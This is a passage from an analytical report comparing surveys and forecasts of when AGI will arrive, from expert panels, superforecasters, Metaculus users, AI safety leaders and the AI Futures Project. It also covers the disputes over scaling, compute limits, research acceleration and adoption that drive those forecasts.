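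The public expects slower progress than the experts do. In the same three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' median on 71% of the questions and more on 21%. Wave 8 showed the same pattern on a question about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. These results don't show when the public expects AGI, but it would be surprising if the public expected it earlier than the experts do.

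### What economists expect

The combined expert result for AGI includes forecasts from the 68 economists on the LEAP panel. A separate study by Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes the results for investors. Participants divided their probability between three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, the fastest of which comes close to AGI. They didn't give a year for AGI, so the study provides no probabilities for its arrival in the 2030s or 2040s.

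According to Klement, economists and the other groups gave broadly similar probabilities for how fast AI will progress, with AI specialists and the public leaning a little more towards rapid progress and superforecasters a little less. The groups disagreed more about economic growth. Even if AI advances rapidly, only people in the AI industry expected growth of more than 4% a year, and Klement suspects that they are partly talking up their own business.

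This gap was even wider in the earlier XPT. Superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would recognize AGI by 2100, but only a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year up to then. Experts put the chance of such growth at 19%. Most superforecasters evidently thought that AGI could exist for decades without transforming the economy, whether because people would adopt it slowly or because some work would still need humans. An economist who predicts modest growth may therefore expect AGI by the same date as a technologist who predicts explosive growth.

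### Did superforecasters change their minds?

Comparing the XPT with LEAP suggests that superforecasters' estimates changed a lot, while experts' estimates hardly changed. The 2026 figures in this table are the overall probabilities calculated above. The superforecasters' figure for 2050 is slightly higher than the 40% they gave for 2047.

| | 2022, XPT | 2026, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 20.5% | a little over 40% |
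| Experts, by 2050 | 45.5% | about 40% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 74.8% | 80% |
| Experts, by 2100 | 85% | 80% |

Superforecasters were already fairly confident in 2022 that AGI would come this century. In the later survey, their probability of AGI by 2100 is only about five percentage points higher, but they place much more of it before 2050. The experts' probabilities are slightly lower than in 2022, despite AI's enormous progress in between. That progress is unlikely to have made experts more doubtful, so the two surveys probably measure somewhat different things.

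The XPT and LEAP forecasts differ in at least four ways. Bostrom's opinion decided the XPT question in 2022, while LEAP's 2026 question required a majority of the panel to accept a detailed definition. XPT participants gave probabilities for fixed years, whereas LEAP participants gave one probability and then named years, and the AI Impacts surveys have shown that this choice of format can shift the dates considerably. The XPT also had teams and incentives for persuasive arguments. It recruited its experts for their knowledge of catastrophic risks, and at most 15 of them answered the Bostrom question, while LEAP draws on several hundred people from computer science, industry, economics and policy.

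A change in wording or format could push both groups towards earlier or later dates, but it would not obviously bring them closer together. If the XPT's few experts expected AGI unusually early even for experts, replacing them with a broader panel would close part of the gap without anyone having changed their mind. That would not explain why the superforecasters' figure rose from 20.5% to over 40%. The earlier sample of about 30 people is a weakness, but chance differences in who was sampled would have to be large to produce that rise.

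Their lead over the experts in 2026 is less secure, because a few different answers could have reversed the order. The medians are only three years apart, the panel has at most 60 superforecasters, and people forecasting distant events tend to favor round numbers such as 2050.

Better evidence of a change of mind comes from a question the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters in LEAP estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months.

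They had reason to move their forecasts further. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he concedes that his own forecasts were also too slow.

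Superforecasters could raise their estimate of AI's impact without expecting AGI any sooner. Asking the Wave 8 question again would test this directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophic risks in the next wave, in May and June 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains no new AGI date.

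## What do forecasting crowds and AI timeline specialists expect?

Metaculus users, AI timeline specialists and leaders in AI safety mostly give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Some think AGI is less likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the few years before 2031, and many still see a sizeable chance that it arrives after 2040.

### The two Metaculus questions

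Metaculus combines its users' entries into one community forecast per question. Two of its questions, both from 2020, concern AGI, and one is much easier to satisfy than the other. For the easier one, Metaculus (2023) defines a "weakly general" AI as a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, meant for a chatbot that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation
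- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, which takes some common sense
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested*, an earlier version of the same question, excludes bundles of specialised programs. Developers can show that their system meets the criteria through a demonstration or a credible statement. If anyone disputes the claim, Anthony (2020), the user who wrote the question, votes on it with two AI experts of his choice.

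The harder question is about the "first general AI system". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send images and audio as well as text. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, includes the same rules. Like the XPT's question on advanced AI, the question also requires broad knowledge and programming skill. According to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, the system must also control a robot well enough to assemble something like a model Ferrari. An AI that outperformed people at every desk job could still fail this robotics requirement.

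The table shows the community forecasts at several dates. The middle half of each forecast runs from the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving to the year by which it has a 75% chance.

| Question | Date of the forecast | Median | Middle half | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | July 2023 | January 2026 | – | 2.5 years |
| Weakly general | July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 – May 2030 | 1.8 years |
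| Weakly general | June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | 2.0 years |
| Weakly general | July 2026 | August 2028 | – | 2.1 years |
| First general | February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 5.1 years |
| First general | October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | 7.6 years |
| First general | March 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6.5 years |
| First general | July 2026 | October 2032 | – | 6.2 years |

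Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported a forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. Since then the forecast date has moved later almost as fast as time has passed, so in the summer of 2026 the median was still about two years away, roughly as it had been for three years.

AI improved a lot over those three years, so the criteria probably explain much of the delay. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, and one trader bet against it because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and single-system requirements. AI companies have little commercial reason to teach their best model a 1980s video game, so an early forecast can fail because nobody has run the test.

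The other question is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Linear interpolation between its October 2025 quartiles gives a probability of about 37% by the end of 2030 and 66% by the end of 2040. That leaves about 29 percentage points in the 2030s and 34 after 2040. The median has since moved eight months earlier, and if the rest of the curve moved with it, the 2030 and 2040 probabilities would be slightly higher.

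In April 2026, the average forecast on Manifold's copy of this question was 2036, more than three years after the Metaculus median. The two crowds may still agree, because a few very late dates can pull an average well past the median. For example, moving 5% of the probability from 2035 to 2100 makes the average more than three years later but leaves a median of 2032 unchanged.

### Leaders in AI safety

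In February 2026, 59 people gave their AGI forecasts before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction and comparable catastrophes. AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than humans. As in ESPAI, this automation only had to be feasible.

The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. 22% of respondents gave 2030 or earlier, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. Of the 59 respondents, 48 also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

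The narrow range of answers reflects only how much respondents disagree about the midpoint, not how uncertain each respondent is. They didn't have to name a year by which they saw a 75% chance of AGI, so the survey can't show how much probability they give to the 2040s.

The definition includes building work and hairdressing, and several respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

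### The automated coder comes before AGI

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed specialist forecasts. Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and his colleagues include Eli Lifland, who is also a superforecaster, and Brendan Halstead. They forecast several milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
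- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the team's threshold for AGI.

The automated coder would come before AGI because programming is only one kind of cognitive work. A company could lay off its programmers and still need people to judge which experiments are worth running, and lawyers and doctors could still be better than any machine. The forecasters expect the later milestones to follow quickly because automated coders would speed up AI research, but how quickly is also uncertain.

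In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence came from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Kokotajlo now thought that this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut his estimate of the task length that an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one.

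By August, the medians had moved a little further forward. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

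The medians are a little over two years apart, but the 90% dates are 40 years apart. Lifland spreads 40 percentage points over the four decades after his median, so his forecast could put considerable probability on the 2030s and 2040s. Halstead's model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Linear interpolation between his dates puts about 20 percentage points in the 2030s. These forecasts are for the coder. AGI comes later, so its probability in the 2030s could be higher.

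The forecasts have long tails partly because progress would slow if AI took longer. In a reply to a reader, an AI Futures Project forecaster noted that computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly in later years. If the coder doesn't arrive soon, each additional year would therefore bring less progress toward it, so the remaining probability spreads over many years.

### How the August forecast works

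Lifland and colleagues' favorite method starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

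Nobody knows the present uplift well. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, put it at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 would give a date in spring 2030, and 4 would give September 2027. Keeping the uplift at 2 but lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten gives early 2030. The simple formula doesn't allow for a slowdown partway through, which could push the date much later.

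The team also extrapolated METR's task lengths and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and in a note to the update the AI Futures Project team conceded that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached similar dates.

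Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Earlier material implied that the forecasters had allowed for such slowdowns, although some had assumed there would be none. As with ESPAI's assumption of undisrupted science, the overall chance of AGI by a given date is lower than the forecast. For example, a 30% risk of a slowdown long enough to delay AGI past that date would reduce a 50% chance to 35%.

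### The November 2026 update

The forecasts moved sharply on 10 November 2026, after METR investigated AI development inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

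All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Lifland's median for that milestone had been around 2030. The forecasters give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A forecast of 65% leaves only 35% for all later years, including the 2030s and 2040s. The team published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

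The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He broadly accepts METR's findings but thinks some people are overreacting to them. His summary of the investigation, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most for extrapolation.

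In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the extrapolations, arguing from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends predict. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends implied.

Naam and METR could both be right, because they measured different things at different companies. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam used little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable detail. Models can improve quickly and still do poorly on long, messy projects. Comparable figures from Anthropic would show whether faster progress at the company has also enabled its models to complete longer real-world tasks.

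The forecasts have reversed direction before. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Three months later, the team was moving its coding dates earlier again. On the LessWrong copy of the April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another timeline specialist first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided they were close to Lifland's, and added that they "aren't that stable on reflection". A specialist's median is best read as a current estimate that may move by years within months.

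### An early median with a late tail

Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten has its median in 2034 and leaves a quarter of the probability after 2045. Straight lines between his 25%, 50% and 75% years divide the probability almost exactly as they divide the Metaculus forecast:

| Period | Metaculus, first general AI, October 2025 | Scott Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 37% | 36% |
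| 2030s | 29% | 28% |
| After 2040 | 34% | 36% |

The similarity is partly coincidence, since the definitions differ. But it shows how a forecaster whose median is 2034 can still see more than a one-in-three chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2040. He allows for late dates partly because AI might struggle to learn continuously on the job, and because a shortage of computing power around 2028 might hold back progress more than he expects. He also gives some weight to the views of intelligent people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

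### Company targets

Statements by heads of AI companies are harder to use, because a target date doesn't come with a probability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an "internal goal" and said the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro. A company could set such a goal whether it had a 20% or an 80% chance of success. The goal also concerns AI research, which is narrower than AGI.

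Anthropic went further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one would have been better and considers it unlikely to come true. Because Anthropic didn't state a probability, readers could learn little about how confident it was even if the prediction failed.

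### Selection or knowledge?

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend their careers on it, so they can be heavily overrepresented among timeline specialists even if studying the subject changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 expect AGI before 2035 and 800 expect it later. If 10% of the 200 and 1% of the 800 become timeline specialists, 20 of the 28 specialists (71%) will expect AGI before 2035, compared with 20% of the original group.

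The summit survey probably has this problem for two reasons. People who think AGI is far off seldom become leaders in AI safety, and critics argued that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook. The organizers agreed that the group leaned that way but said attendees held a wide range of views.

Specialists' similar dates are only partly independent because they borrow from one another, as some XPT participants borrowed from other forecasts. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and, within it, to Lifland's later dates. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for coding uplift partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought it should be longer.

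Specialists may still expect AGI sooner because they know more. They follow the measurements closely, and some have worked at AI companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. The finding is also about worry, and people can worry about AI without expecting AGI soon.

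The expectation that AGI will arrive soon has also spread beyond the specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Presumably few of them chose a career in national security because of AI timelines, but they may have taken their expectations from the same companies and specialists.

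Track records are a better test, because a group selected only for early expectations should keep predicting faster progress than occurs. The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. In August 2026, its forecasters judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario. In November, they concluded from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the same scenario. The forecasters graded themselves both times, and the second result depends on an estimate for a single company.

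## How do the groups differ over the 2030s and 2040s, and why?

The groups disagree most about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. They disagree much less about how likely it is to arrive in the 2040s, partly because people who expect it soon have little probability left for later decades.

In the table, an asterisk marks an interpolated or otherwise estimated figure, and a blank cell means the group gave no figure to work from. The last two columns are in percentage points.

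| Group | Asked | Event | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | In the 2030s | In the 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2019 | HLMI, easier definition | 5% | 18% | 34% | 13 | 16 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 7–11%* | 20.5% | 6–10* | 10–13* |
| XPT experts | 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 3% | 19–24%* | 45.5% | 16–21* | 21–27* |
| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 18%* | 37–42%* | 51–56%* | 19–25* | 9–19* |
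| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | | 46%* | | | |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | First general AI system | 37%* | 66%* | over 75% | 29* | 9–34* |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of roles | 25% | | | | |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI matches top experts | 50%* | 76–90%* | under 90% | 26–40* | under 14* |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | | 22%* | 40%* | at most 22* | 18* |
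| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | | | just over 40%* | | |

Kokotajlo's entries are ranges because his forecast reaches 76% in January 2037 and 90% sometime after 2050. In November 2026, his team moved its forecasts to earlier dates, so the timeline in this row may already be too late.

### Contrasts that survive the definitions

Superforecasters and experts disagreed widely in 2022, when both groups answered the same question in the same months. By 2026, when they again answered a shared question, the gap had almost disappeared. Differences in wording can't explain either result, though the 2022 groups were small.

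Metaculus users and LEAP experts are much further apart, with a median of 2033 for Metaculus and an overall median of about 2057 for the experts, even though the forecasts were made within about half a year of each other. It is hard to tell which definition is stricter. Metaculus requires robotics and LEAP doesn't, but LEAP's demanding standard for desk work, its price limit and its panel vote could add years. They would have to add about 24 years to explain the whole gap, so at least some of it is probably real disagreement about the technology.

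ESPAI researchers gave HLMI a 37–42% chance by 2040, while LEAP experts gave AGI 22%. This is surprising because HLMI is stricter about physical work and cost, and the researchers answered two and a half years earlier, both of which should make their forecasts later. However, the researchers assumed that science would continue undisrupted, and AI Impacts averaged their probabilities, whereas the LEAP figure comes from medians. Such choices can move a forecast by many points, so the gap is weak evidence that the two groups hold different views.

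The groups also disagree about the 2030s more than their figures for that decade suggest. Metaculus users give the decade 29 points and ESPAI researchers give it 19 to 25. For anyone planning on the assumption that 2030 ends without AGI, the Metaculus forecast implies a 46% chance of arrival during the next decade (29 of the remaining 63 points), the ESPAI forecast implies 23% to 30%, and Kokotajlo's implies more than half.

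### Disagreement within a group

Individual researchers differ from one another more than the groups do. Adamczewski reports the raw answers of ESPAI respondents who received fixed years in 2023 and gave the probability of HLMI by each:

| Years ahead | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Twenty years ahead means late 2043. Interpolated to that date, the groups' forecasts range from roughly 12% for the XPT superforecasters to just over 70% for Metaculus users. The middle 70% of researchers spanned a wider range, from 4% to 75%. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years also disagreed widely. Their 50% dates ran from 2030 (7 years ahead) at the 15th percentile to 2073 (50 years ahead) at the 85th.

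Group averages vary less than individual answers, so a fairer measure is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. The ESPAI respondents' answers span 71 points between the 15th and 85th percentiles, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 34 points if the answers roughly follow a bell curve. The group forecasts for late 2043 have a standard deviation of about 19 points. If every group is as divided as the ESPAI respondents, differences between groups make up 19² / (19² + 34²), or about a quarter, of the total variance. That share is probably too high, because the groups answered different questions in different years.

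In Adamczewski's histograms, researchers' HLMI forecasts spread across the whole range of probabilities, whereas their forecasts for full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, near zero and near certainty. In 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* asked a looser question, whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Those canvassed were almost evenly split, with 45% thinking it likely and 49% unlikely.

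A person's profession is therefore a poor predictor of their forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by human researchers, notes that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Four disputes about AI itself explain more of the variation in forecasts.

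### Are current methods enough?

As developers train larger models with more data and computing power, the models' errors fall along a predictable curve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. Those who think current methods are enough see no reason for the pattern to stop just before AGI. They expect smaller improvements, such as better training techniques and access to tools, to fix the remaining weaknesses.

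Sceptics can accept the curve and still doubt that it leads to AGI, because it predicts technical error, not general competence. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the curve predicted. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of how the world works and can't plan properly. He proposes a different architecture that learns from observation. The RAND report also includes an estimate that high-quality human text may run out between 2026 and 2032.

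Developers can replace some of that text with material that models generate. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and AI has improved fastest in those fields. Business strategies and scientific hypotheses are harder to check. LEAP experts seem to take this unevenness seriously. On the question about the Millennium Prize Problems that Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of success by 2040, nearly three times the 22% chance of AGI by 2040 that the panel's later answers imply.

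A forecaster's position in this dispute can greatly change the probability they give each decade. If current methods are enough, AGI should arrive in the late 2020s or the 2030s. If AGI needs a new idea, its arrival is much harder to predict. For example, if researchers had a constant 3% chance each year, starting in 2031, of finding the idea and building AGI with it, the chance of arrival would be 26% in the 2030s and 19% in the 2040s. There would be a more than 50% chance that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2050.

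Some sceptics go further and argue that current systems could not help much with finding the new idea, because it requires a conceptual leap they can't make. If so, AI also couldn't speed up progress by designing its own successor. But not all sceptics of current methods expect AGI to arrive late. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer.

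### Will AI speed up AI research?

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues presented the argument that such a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents were divided, and the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10% for two years after HLMI, rising to 60% for thirty years after.

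A research speedup from AI can bring HLMI forward only if it starts before HLMI arrives, while AI can still do just part of the job. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on this, described in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). They asked 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

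The study measured progress in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Bengio and colleagues put recent growth in training compute at about fivefold a year. Studies of language models suggest that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. Effective compute therefore grows about fifteenfold a year, or about 11 million-fold over six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to increase about 3,400-fold a year. If computing power kept growing fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve nearly 700-fold a year instead of threefold.

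The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. It therefore seems that success on month-long projects would persuade superforecasters, but success on day-long research tasks would not, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

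There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have changed these medians considerably. METR calls the results only suggestive and says that some participants may have understood the definitions differently. The event also has to happen before 2029, so a forecaster who expects the same acceleration in 2032 would give it a low probability.

Sceptics of a feedback loop reasonably argue that AI research needs large experiments as well as clever researchers, and that experiments take time and scarce computing power however quickly AI can write the code. Efficiency gains may also get harder to find. But METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which suggests that these bottlenecks haven't prevented a substantial speedup at one company. The estimate doesn't settle whether progress will reach the pilot study's threshold of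 a threefold speedup lasting two years, but the study's participants would probably give higher figures today.

People's employers may influence their views on explosive growth more than their views on other questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. As with arrival dates, inside knowledge or a personal stake could explain the difference. The sample can't show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview and the interviewers looked for some candidates through papers on self-improving AI.

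If the feedback loop is strong, probability shifts from the 2040s to the 2030s or earlier. If AI becomes good at research but progress doesn't accelerate, the probability should stay more evenly spread, with more of it remaining in the 2040s.

### Will computing power run short around 2030?

Bengio and colleagues consider it technically feasible for training compute to keep growing fivefold a year until about 2030. By then, chip production could support training runs using 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, ten times what the current trend requires. Electricity is a tighter constraint, since the largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts and efforts under way in the United States can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts.

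Money becomes a problem soon afterwards. The compute for one of the largest training runs cost about $500 million in early 2026. If compute per run keeps growing fivefold a year and the price of compute halves every two years, spending per run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, reaching around $280 billion in 2031 and $3.5 trillion in 2033. No company could plausibly pay that much, so growth in compute has to slow in the early 2030s unless prices fall much faster.

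Forecasters who think that computing power drives AI progress would therefore see the years up to about 2032 as an unusually good chance to reach AGI. They would give a lot of probability to the early 2030s and much less to the 2040s, when compute would grow more slowly.

Slower growth in compute may not slow AI by the same amount, because efficiency might keep improving and researchers could find methods that need less data or hardware. But companies use most of their computing power for research and development, so a shortage could also slow efficiency gains.

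The groups hardly differ in how much data center capacity they expect by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts in the world's largest data centers by then, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 86 and the public 83. Some panelists saw the construction as a financial bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring in enough revenue to justify the cost.

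LEAP's forecasts of METR's task lengths suggest that many experts expect a slowdown even before 2030. In April 2026, AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, which is close to the long-run trend. But the experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, which implies a doubling only every two and a half to three years or so after 2026.

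Superforecasters gave 2028 for eight-hour tasks, so they expected faster progress than the experts on this question. The calculation is only approximate because it combines the medians of two questions. Still, a fourfold or fivefold slowdown is hard to explain as a statistical accident, and it would also fit the experts' low probability of AGI by 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its announcement of the results doesn't include the answers. The explanations from METR's pilot study are a partial substitute. Experts in that study generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI. Superforecasters were split on whether it did, and they doubted that AGI would quickly transform society because they expected technical and physical barriers as well as human intervention.

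### Should cost and adoption count?

A laboratory could have AI that matches professionals years before anyone can buy it at an affordable price. A demonstration would be enough to meet Metaculus's definition, but the system would not meet LEAP's until it was on sale at such a price.

Company secrecy could explain some of the difference in dates. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers, and of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while only a fifth expected a public release. A company might keep a model internal to preserve its advantage over competitors or to save its limited computing power for its own research. An internal system could count as AGI under a definition based on capability but fail LEAP's requirement. If the company released it two years later, LEAP's date would also be two years later,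 even if everyone agreed about what the system could do.

Adoption can also take much longer in some industries than in others. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. People who expect slow adoption also point to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others reply that electricity couldn't help factories reorganize, whereas AGI could adapt to an organization and solve many of its own deployment problems.

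Slow adoption should not directly affect forecasts of when AGI becomes feasible, but it could delay the technology itself because developers need revenue to pay for larger training runs. If customers adopt AI too slowly to cover these costs, investors may cut their spending, and progress could slow before the physical limits constrain it.

Some forecasters reach very low probabilities by listing every condition AGI requires, such as better algorithms, cheap chips, capable robots and political stability, and multiplying the probabilities. Ten independent conditions with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all being met. But the conditions probably aren't independent, because AI good enough to solve the remaining software problems would also help to design chips and robots. Success on one condition therefore makes the others more likely. How strongly forecasters link the conditions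 can determine whether they expect AGI in the 2030s or after 2050.

### Whose forecasts have been accurate?

Most groups have been too cautious in their forecasts of AI benchmarks. In LEAP's fourth wave, from November to December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the set of problems from one calendar quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

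A reader replied below the post that the result was less dramatic than it looked. The set had only 15 problems, of which earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five. A quarter of the superforecasters were also closer to the result than the median, having predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

Forecasts for METR's task lengths also soon looked low. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours at 80% success, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

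The XPT record is similar. In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress on three benchmarks in competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* says the superforecasters' predictions about computing power were very wrong and gives their 2022 AGI forecast little weight. AI experts also did better than superforecasters in Todd's comparison of later forecasts.

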